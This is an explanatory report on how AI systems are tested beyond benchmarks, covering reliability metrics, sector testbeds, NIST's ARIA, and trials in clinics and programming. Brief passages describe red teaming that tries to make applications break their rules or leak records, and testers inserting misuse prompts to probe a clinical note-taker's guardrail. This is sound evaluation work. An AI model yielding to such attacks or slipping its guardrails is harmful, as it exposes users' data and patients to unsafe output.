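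Testing cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's reliability target. It would require three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid this problem for software on which lives depend.

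AI models tend to fail on the same things, so having a second chatbot check the first catches fewer errors than it would if their failures were independent. If each fails once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10,000. In one family of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures.

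The county could reasonably settle for supporting a failure rate below 1%. That would take 299 different cases without a failure, which is a large but manageable job for its caseworkers. For the rarer mistakes that would do the most harm, such as closing a family's case by accident, it would be better to prevent the chatbot from taking the action at all.

### Objections to the metrics

One objection is that high enough accuracy ensures reliability, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle, but they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. By the same calculation as before, demonstrating that level of accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 cases without a failure.

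The weights in the reliability score are harder to defend. Consistency, predictability and robustness count equally only for simplicity, and the choice affects the ranking. On the tracker, the second-ranked agent would come first if judged by consistency alone, and the seventh would come first if judged by robustness alone, although it completes only half its tasks. The researchers invite users to choose their own weights, which would make scores from different organisations hard to compare. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses similar metrics but deliberately keeps them separate. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a bank can't lower them after seeing how its agent did.

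Critics may also question scoring agents on whether they take the same path every time. An agent that varies its approach may get round an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be little use. The researchers agree that users can leave this metric out where variety is welcome. Without it, the first four agents on the tracker stay in the same order. In a benefits office, a chatbot needs to follow a fixed order only for some steps. It can ask about income before or after it asks about children, but it must check the applicant's identity before opening the file.

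## Sector testbeds and sandboxes: how they work and what the pilots reported

Benchmarks and reliability metrics test an AI system away from the hospital, farm or office where people will use it. Sector testbeds bring more of that setting into the test. Testbed programmes in Europe, Singapore, Britain and the United States have published some useful case reports, but hardly any figures on how well the tested products worked afterwards.

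### Four ways to build a sector test

Sector tests follow four designs, which differ in what the testers hold fixed.

| Design | Held fixed | Free to vary | For the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector benchmark | Questions, answer key and scoring | Only the system | 500 questions on benefits rules |
| Simulated workplace | Software, records and cases | What the system and its users do | A copy of the county's application system, with made-up families |
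| Physical test site | The place and its equipment | Weather, noise, materials | A voice version at a desk in a noisy waiting room |
| Supervised trial in a live service | Who may use the system, what it may do, who can stop it | The cases, which arrive as they would anyway | Real applications, with a caseworker approving each one |

Methods lower in the table give testers less control. A benchmark gives every system the same questions, so even a small difference between two systems can be informative. In a live trial, each chatbot serves different applicants, so the county would need many more cases to detect a difference between them. But a live trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about, such as applicants who photograph the wrong side of a letter.

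Mistakes in a live trial also affect real people, so someone has to be able to step in. If a caseworker corrects every wrong answer before it reaches the applicant, the trial measures the chatbot and the caseworker together. Some testers use a shadow run instead, in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This is safe, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the output.

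A regulatory sandbox may contain any of these tests or none, since some sandboxes consist mainly of meetings about which rules apply.

A benchmark's organisers supply the questions and the answer key. In the other designs, a hospital, farm or agency often supplies the site or records, and usually decides with the developer or tester what result is good enough. None of the programmes described here appears to have set a common pass mark.

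### A benchmark for chemistry

Scale AI built the sector benchmark DualChem with NIST's testing centre and published it in October 2026. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

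Scale scores the accuracy of the answers. It also compares the model's assessment of how serious a question is with the experts', and records whether the model answers or refuses.

Scale says it is interested in uplift, or how much a model helps a novice. The scores measure uplift only indirectly, because no novices take part. A model may know the right answer but be unable to guide a novice through the work, or the novice might have found the same answer in a textbook. Scale leaves it to the government to decide which scores are worrying.

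### Europe's test sites

The European Union has gone furthest in setting up physical test sites. It co-funds four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs): agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. The European Commission puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each and more than €220 million in total, and it shares the cost with the member states. Any technology provider in Europe can apply to test a product at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, which run roughly from a prototype that works in a realistic setting to a finished system.

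Each facility is a network spread over several sites. Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health* describes a five-year project that began in January 2023, with 52 partners in nine countries, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin. TEF-Health offers companies data, computing power, laboratory tests, help with EU law and "living labs", where people try out the companies' products in near-everyday conditions. AI-MATTERS lets start-ups and small firms run trials on production lines free of charge, according to Barbieri's *TEF* (2025). CitCom.ai offers traffic management platforms, digital twins (computer models of real systems) and access to real city infrastructure, according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026).

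Technical support and help with compliance make up much of what the developer receives. LNE, a French testing laboratory, says the services prepare small companies for the EU's AI Act and can lead to CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU rules.

FIWARE's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* was too generous when it likened the newly opened TEFs to Euro NCAP, the car crash-testing programme. Euro NCAP puts different makers' cars through the same crashes and publishes a star rating for each. The Commission's overview of the TEFs mentions no common test and no public ratings, so a hospital can't look up how two products compared.

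Two outside reviews cover the facilities briefly. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that EU-funded AI infrastructure, including testing facilities, had been slow to start. The European Commission (2024) replied that the infrastructure was fully operational as of March 2024 and would soon deliver its full benefits. Technopolis Group reviewed the whole funding programme for the Commission in its *Interim Evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026) and counted the facilities among the programme's major achievements, based on surveys, interviews, case studies, a public consultation and desk research.

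Those methods can show that the sites exist and whether their customers are satisfied, but not whether a weeding robot that went through agrifoodTEF pulls up fewer crops than one that didn't. The Commission's overview, last updated in September 2026, includes no count of services delivered and no outcome data. To judge the facilities, one would want each product's error rate before and after its time there, measured on the same held-back cases, and its record in use, but none of these figures appear to be public.

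### Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an outside party had to test the whole application, not just the underlying language model, and the application had to be live or intended to go live.

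The AI Verify Foundation reports that 16 of the pilot's 17 products were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. The pilot therefore shows how organisations test products they have already chosen, but not whether testing keeps bad products out of use.

The organisations themselves decided which risks to test. Most chose accuracy and robustness, compliance with industry rules, or harmful content. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. Most built test data for their own application, and they relied mainly on human reviewers and judge models to mark the results.

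One of the reports, AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), describes its method in detail. Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises the reports from a colonoscopy and from the tissue samples taken during it, and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary, but it wasn't sure it could trust the automatic metric it had been using.

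SoftServe, the consultancy that did the testing, split the task in two. For about 100 anonymised old reports, it compared eight extracted facts, such as the number of polyps, with answers the hospital's experts had prepared. It then compared the application's final recommendation with the correct one. The guidelines are explicit enough to write as a computer program, so the testers didn't need a judge model. The exercise took the two teams around 30 hours.

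In testing, the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when a patient has two findings that each call for an early repeat examination. If the application misses one, the other still leads to the right advice. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted this as a success, although the same mistake could harm a patient who has only the missed finding.

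The report is less convincing when it says that extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. It also describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, so they would match the reference whether or not they were correct.

The accuracy results are confidential. Even a perfect result on 100 reports would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%, and the testers thought 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. They suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact and flag any it extracted with low confidence. The report doesn't say whether the hospital made these changes.

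A follow-on programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It continues to match organisations with testers, and it aims to inform testing standards and develop a market for outside testing. The pilot's lessons also went into Singapore's Starter Kit. Participants also wanted common standards for what to test and a way to accredit testers. Some testers would rather grade products than pass or fail them. *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a five-level scale with separate indicators for each use. Its developers want non-technical decision-makers to be able to read it.

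### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, mainly to find out where existing rules are hard to apply to AI. The pilot received 40 applications, took on five products and completed work on four, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase accepted seven of 51 applications. A third phase opened for applications in October 2026 and will concentrate on monitoring products after they go on sale. MHRA's *AI Airlock* has the current details.

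MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three testing environments, whose names can mislead. The "simulation" environment is a workshop in which experts discuss invented scenarios. In the "virtual" environment, the company runs its product on controlled data. The "real-world" environment places the product in its intended setting but keeps it separate from clinical decisions. MHRA says the term indicates retrospective or synthetic data, not a clinical investigation. Four of the seven products went through only the simulation workshop. None had a supervised trial in a live service, as this report uses the term.

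Workshops can still expose a problem with a test. Octopath, a system that examines tissue images for cancer, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. If the test treats the pathologists' counts as correct, every extra cell that Octopath correctly finds is scored as a mistake. NHS England tested a tool for summarising hospital stays and concluded that a judge model was not enough on its own to show that the summaries were safe.

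MHRA helped to design the tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results. Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the programme independently and found that participants were very satisfied with how MHRA ran it but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts said that testing should last six to 12 months, whereas companies had about five months. The evaluation covers how the programme was run and does not measure whether patients were any safer.

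### A note-taking system with its safeguards on and off

The fullest public account of a single product comes from TORTUS AI, which describes its clinical note-taking tool, TORTUS, in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). TORTUS uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the consultation and a language model to draft the note, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. The company has self-certified TORTUS as a Class I medical device, a category in which no outside body checks how the maker monitors its product.

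The company chose a risk that is partly medical and partly legal. Language models sometimes add statements that have no basis in the consultation. If such a statement could lead a clinician to change a diagnosis or prescription, the product is influencing medical decisions, which the company calls drift. This goes beyond the product's declared purpose and might place it in a higher class.

TORTUS has two safeguards. One, the Shell, checks each part of the draft against the transcript and any notes the clinician has typed in, and deletes or rewrites anything unsupported. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types to block instructions such as a request for a treatment plan. The company ran the same consultations with each safeguard on and off, which is a good design because differences between patients can't explain the results. It used simulated consultations, mostly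 from public datasets, and then real ones in a shadow run.

To measure drift, a program split each note into short chunks and looked for support for each one. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then assessed whether each unsupported chunk could change a diagnosis, change a prescription, or plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. A note counted as showing drift if any chunk met at least one of these three criteria.

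| Shell | Context Guardrail | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% (probably a misprint) |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 10% | 20% |

The 30% figure seems to show that the guardrail helped in real consultations, but the company's statistical analysis found no effect. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure depends only on the percentage. At 30% it would be 0.46, but the case study gives 0.49, which fits a figure of about 40%. The other seven percentages match their standard deviations. If the true figure is about 40%, the guardrail made no difference, and the table is consistent with the analysis.

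The guardrail reduced drift by 14 percentage points in the simulation because the testers had inserted a prompt into every consultation, and some of these prompts openly asked for a diagnosis and treatment. Only 15% of the real consultations contained any typed text, and clinicians seldom tried to misuse the product. If one real consultation in 100 contained such a prompt, and the guardrail helped as much there as in the simulation, the overall reduction would be 0.14 points, which is too small for a test of this size to detect. The company may be right that the guardrail protects against rare misuse, but its real-world test cannot show whether it does.

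The Shell reduced unsupported text in both settings. In the real consultations, the share of chunks that were unsupported fell from 3.0% to 1.0% with the Shell alone, a reduction of about two-thirds. TORTUS's website article *Hardening The Shell* reports a 92.7% reduction in detected hallucinations, from a shadow run on more than 150,000 consultations. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a hospital that read only the website would probably expect too much of the Shell.

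Even the smaller figure covers only precision, the share of the note that the sources support. The company did not report how much of the consultation the note left out. A safeguard that deletes doubtful text can raise precision while removing something true and important. The Shell also checks for much the same fault that the test counts, so an invented statement that both miss will appear in neither result.

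With both safeguards on, 20% of real notes showed drift, but not all of these notes are dangerous. Most of the drift in the simulated notes fell into the catch-all category. In one example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. The case study reports this category of drift in 12% of simulated notes with both safeguards on, which is impossible if only 10% showed any drift.

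The case study reports no resulting change to the product, and both safeguards were already in use before the Airlock began. The company did build a platform for testing different settings on real consultations without storing patients' data, and it plans to use the platform in future research. It also proposed that regulators set thresholds for drift but did not suggest any, so the case study does not establish whether 20% is acceptable. The Airlock's experts favoured a measure that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are, and the MHRA later recommended clearer guidance for AI products in general.

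### What the United States has built

The National Science Foundation has funded several of the testbeds that the AI Action Plan asked for. According to the Wilson Center, it has also announced a $400 million network of programmable cloud laboratories, to which it is contributing $380 million. The Wilson Center's review gives no results from AI products tested at any of the sites.

Under the TEST AI Act, a Senate bill, NIST and the Department of Energy would run a pilot programme of testbeds to measure the reliability, privacy, security and bias of AI systems, mainly those for federal agencies. The testbeds would be due within two years. Ben Ray Luján introduced the bill on 7 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. Seven months later, congress.wiki (2025) listed no further progress.

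The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, has a more practical arrangement with NIST's testing centre. Their March 2026 agreement is meant to improve the evaluation of models on USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal staff. The centre will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and support hands-on testing within real federal workflows. The two also promise guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. GSA's announcement included no results. If the tests use agencies' own tasks, they could provide evidence of how well the models do that work.

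To check whether such tests predict a product's later performance, the agencies would also have to record how their purchases turn out. According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### Local fit and missing comparisons

The people who run these programmes designed the tests to fit particular settings, which is a good reply to the complaint that their results aren't comparable. The main advice from Singapore's pilot is to "test what matters" in one's own context. The AI Verify Foundation notes that a clinical application has to meet a stricter standard than a customer service chatbot. The MHRA similarly warns that a national benchmarking dataset may not replace validation at the place of use.

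But a local test can still include a comparison. Changi General Hospital could have asked doctors to summarise the same 100 reports under ordinary time pressure and counted their mistakes too. TORTUS AI compared its product with and without safeguards, but not with the notes clinicians write themselves. Clinicians in the Airlock said they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The product's precision was 98.9% with both safeguards on, but the published results don't show whether that is better or worse than current practice.

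The pilots also can't show how common any fault is. Their participants volunteered, and a company that expected an embarrassing result had little reason to apply. The MHRA chose products for the regulatory questions they raised, not as a sample of the market. Figures such as 33 participating organisations in Singapore or €220 million in Europe measure the amount of activity, not how accurate the products are.

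A single case can still be strong evidence that something is possible. The hospital's test showed that correct advice can rest on wrong facts, and the TORTUS test showed that a safeguard can work well in a simulation but make no measurable difference in ordinary use. The county could look for both problems in its own testbed. If it also kept each chatbot's test results and had caseworkers log the errors they found over the following year, it could check whether the results had predicted those errors.

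## Trials with real users and real work

A sector pilot can show where a product goes wrong. It can show whether the product helps people only by comparing how they do with and without it, and hardly any of the pilots did that. NIST's ARIA programme doesn't make that comparison either, but it adds people to an ordinary test, which is enough to change the results.

### One application, three kinds of test

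ARIA tests each application in three ways. In model testing, an engineer runs a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then fill in a questionnaire. For the benefits chatbot, the three tests might be a list of standard questions, an attempt to extract another family's records, and a week of use by volunteer applicants.

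Five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications did harmless jobs that stood in for riskier ones. According to the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), a TV guide that must not give away later episodes represents a model that guards dangerous information. A meal planner represents products that serve some groups worse than others, and a travel planner represents models that state falsehoods confidently.

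This lets NIST run tests without real secrets or private data, but models may handle a stand-in differently from the real risk. Developers work hard to stop models from explaining how to make a pathogen, but they presumably put much less effort into stopping them from revealing the ending of a television series such as *Friends*.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST combines such labels with the testers' questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. For each kind of test that involves users, the index averages the annotators' score and the testers' score. Model testing has no users, so it has only the annotators' score. The overall score is the highest score among the three kinds of test.

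NIST (2025) gives example results for three applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did worst on the script and best with ordinary users. The script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg, Hall and colleagues suggest three explanations for these results in *Branching Out* (2025). Users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the application may handle isolated automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

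The detailed scores make it unlikely that users overlooking faults is the main explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted and field dialogues. On those questions alone, the meal planner averages 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for field testing. Users who overlook faults can't cause that difference, because annotators judged both sets. The travel planner's average rises instead, from 0.72 on the script to 2.13 in the field, so no fixed reduction would convert a scripted score into a field score.

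The overall score also depends on NIST's use of the median (the middle value) instead of the average to combine field testers' ratings. The TV guide's five questionnaire items scored 5, 1.67, 5, 5 and 0, which have a median of 5 and an average of 3.33. If NIST had used the average at that step, the TV guide's overall score would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would have been its worst result.

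Some of the labels look doubtful too. All three applications scored exactly 4.69 for superfluous information in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three different products are unlikely to match so closely, so these scores probably reflect the annotators or the processing more than the applications. When NIST asked annotators the basic question of whether an application had broken one of its rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741.

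Greenberg and colleagues say the index can't yet rank models because it doesn't account for uncertainty. The three examples are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA is not a certification scheme. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation.

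*Reality Check* (2025) argues that field testing is less prone to contamination than a benchmark, since developers can't easily anticipate what thousands of different testers will type. But the pilot's field testers had little at stake. They said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the questionnaire didn't record whether they did. The pilot also had no group that planned meals without the application, so it can't show whether the planner helped anyone.

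### Good models, lost users

The University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 participants from the general public, including a control group without AI. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that language models working alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These participants did no better than the control group, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026).

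The 94.9% is a good measure of how the models perform alone on a case that somebody has already written up with the relevant facts included. In medical self-assessment, a member of the public first has to decide which symptoms to mention, and the figure doesn't cover that step. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls this the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone agreed with the one they finally accepted in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

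*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes language models' failure to notice missing information to their training, which teaches them to continue the text they are given. That seems plausible, but it can't be a complete explanation, because a model can also learn to ask questions first or follow an instruction to do so.

A rough calculation shows why a better model may not help much. Suppose 60% of applicants tell the benefits chatbot every fact that matters, the chatbot answers 91% of those cases correctly, and 80% of applicants who get a correct answer act on it properly. If a missing fact always leads to a wrong application, the share of correct applications is:

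0.60 × 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.44

A chatbot that never made a mistake would raise this figure only to 48%. If the chatbot's accuracy stayed the same but it asked about lodgers and second jobs, so that 90% of applicants gave all the facts, the figure would rise to 66%. An ordinary benchmark would measure only the first improvement.

The Oxford trial has two limitations. It used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which date from 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. Participants also worked from written scenarios instead of their own symptoms. People may describe their own pain better than pain they have read about, or worse if they are afraid.

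A later evaluation of ChatGPT Health suggests that problems remain in newer products. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice shifted were 11.7 times as high (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) when the prompt mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. Unlike the Oxford trial, this evaluation measured the product's recommendations and not what people did with them. It shows that a user's framing can make the advice worse even when the prompt contains the relevant facts.

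### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Results can differ when the user is a trained clinician. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as the officer types them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning for serious ones. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but may overrule it.

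Two studies tested the tool, both using GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed a rollout in which Penda randomly gave the tool to half its clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a registered trial whose main outcome was patients' health.

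| | Rollout study | Registered trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,579 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Efforts to increase use | Coaching, local champions, feedback on each clinician's rank | No added incentives |
| Diagnosis, as judged from the notes | 16% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI |
| Treatment, as judged from the notes | 13% fewer errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high with AI |
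| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

(The abstract of the rollout study gives 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

The notes improved substantially. Korom and colleagues report that the tool would prevent one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 55% to 48%. The physicians who rated the notes didn't know which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the independently led trial also found better notes.

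Neither study found a significant difference in patients' health. In the trial, treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08, where 1 means no difference).

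The direction of the effect probably changed after adjustment because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, which left some clinics with many more patients in one group than the other. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is still compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

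The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates tend to agree even when the clinics' own data provide little evidence.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, since most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. With the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large short-term benefit but weak evidence about a small one.

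### Better notes or better care

Whether AI Consult works depends partly on whether better notes mean better care. Agweyu and colleagues argue that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually improve health, and that 14 days may be too short to see the effect. A sceptic could answer that the tool comments on the notes, so it may improve them more than the care. An officer warned about a missing blood pressure reading may measure the patient's blood pressure or type in a reading already taken. The rating physicians saw only the notes, so they couldn't tell which had happened.

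One likely reason good advice didn't have more effect in the trial is that clinicians often didn't follow it fully. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered a red warning and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

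Korom and colleagues had run into the same problem in the first month of the rollout, when clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious concerns unresolved than colleagues who never saw the warnings. Penda then began coaching its staff and telling them how they ranked, and the tool's effect grew. A benchmark of medical knowledge would not detect two other practical problems: the tool had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

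People can also make a tool safer in use than its test score suggests. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A benchmark would count all 42 as failures, but in a clinic an output can harm a patient only if the officer acts on it. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harm, and officers who learn to trust the warnings may stop checking them.

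A clinician and the tool together can catch what either would miss alone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, which the tool could not have done, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She said that on any other day she would have missed the defect and the child "would have just gone home."

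The rollout study also tested GPT-4.1 as a cheaper alternative to physicians for grading visits. Physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while GPT-4.1's showed 22% fewer. A study that relied on the model's ratings would still have found that the tool helped, but would have overstated the benefit by about two-thirds.

### Standards that nobody wrote into the test

Unlike in medicine, a computer can check much of the work in programming, but the checks don't cover everything. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which nearly 40% of the solutions from code-generating systems contained security weaknesses, although such systems score well on tests of whether code works. A program can pass every test and still let a stranger read the database, and its score won't reflect this unless somebody writes a test for it.

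The research group METR found a similar gap when it asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Maintainers also want code that is readable, fits the rest of the project and doesn't break anything else, and few projects have automatic tests for all of that.

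A strict test can also make a tool look less useful than it is. If the chatbot fills in 19 boxes correctly and one incorrectly, a test that marks each application as a whole scores it as a failure. A caseworker who spots the mistake can fix it in a minute and may still save half an hour. The saving disappears if the caseworker has to recheck all 20 boxes to find the mistake, and only a study of caseworkers at work can show which happens.

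METR measured this kind of trade-off in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Other evaluations that rely on users' impressions may be similarly misleading, including the survey in which every responding clinician with AI Consult said that it had improved their care.

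The slowdown is probably out of date, since the tools were from early 2025 and the programmers knew their projects unusually well. METR started a larger repeat but reported in February 2026 that the results were hard to interpret, because many programmers kept out of the experiment tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The new estimates leaned towards a time saving but may be too low, because the missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most.

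Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before

The formula measures assistance if "before" means the same person working without AI at the same time. It measures learning or loss of skill if "before" means the person's ability before they first used the tool, and they are later tested without it. A caseworker could perform better with AI and still lose skill.

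During the rollout of AI Consult, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians' own practice improved, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid a warning. Having them work without the tool for a month would help to distinguish these explanations, particularly if someone observed the consultations as well as reading the notes.

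Mondal and Bhardwaj draw on 28 cases in which an AI system did well on a test but didn't prove useful in practice. The cases show that this problem occurs in several fields, including education, law, medicine and software. They can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them to illustrate failure.

### What a trial would cost the county

The benefits office could run its own trial, randomly giving half of its applicants the chatbot and the other half the existing website. Caseworkers would check the finished applications without knowing which group each came from. If 70% of applications through the website are correct, the county would need about 2,500 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. A large office could easily reach that number, and the trial would test whether the county's own applicants submit more correct applications with the chatbot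 than with the website.

The trial would also have to count the applicants who gave up. If the chatbot drove away people with complicated lives, the remaining applications would be simpler, and a larger share would be correct even if the chatbot helped nobody. The fair measure is the number of correct applications in each group divided by the number of people assigned to that group, whether or not they finished.

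The result would arrive late. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026. By then, newer models had replaced GPT-4o at the frontier, and they describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A county trial could be faster, since assessing an application takes less time than assessing a patient's recovery, but the vendor may still change the model partway through. The county could ask the vendor to freeze the version during the trial, or at least to log every change so that analysts can compare results before and after each one.

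Who takes part also limits how far the results apply. Penda's clinics are urban and private, with digital records and regular audits, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good where care is worse. It might also do less good there if nobody has time to read the warnings. In the county, applicants who agree to join a trial may be more comfortable with computers than those who refuse.

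When the next model arrives, the county can replay the saved conversations through it to look for obvious faults before deciding whether to run another trial. A replay takes little work, but it stops being realistic as soon as the new chatbot asks a different question, because the saved reply answers the old one. The replay then can't show whether the real applicant would have mentioned the lodger.

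## Performance at new sites and after deployment

Few buyers run a new trial each time a vendor updates a model or another office installs it. Most evidence about AI systems at new sites, or in their second year of use, comes from observation, where researchers compare a system's outputs with what happened afterwards in ordinary work. Medicine has the most evidence of this kind because hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to patients. Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from a hospital that took no part in developing it.

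### Three causes of change

Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' age, blood tests and vital signs. The model's accuracy can change at a second hospital for three reasons, which also apply to the benefits chatbot.

| Cause | Sepsis model | Benefits chatbot | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases | Sepsis is rarer | More applicants are self-employed | Reweight the test result, or recalibrate the model |
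| Different recording or equipment | Blood results arrive later | Applicants photograph their payslips instead of typing figures | Convert the data, or retrain on local data |
| Different relation between signs and outcome | Doctors order the same test for other reasons | The legislature changes an income limit | Collect new outcomes, and usually retrain |

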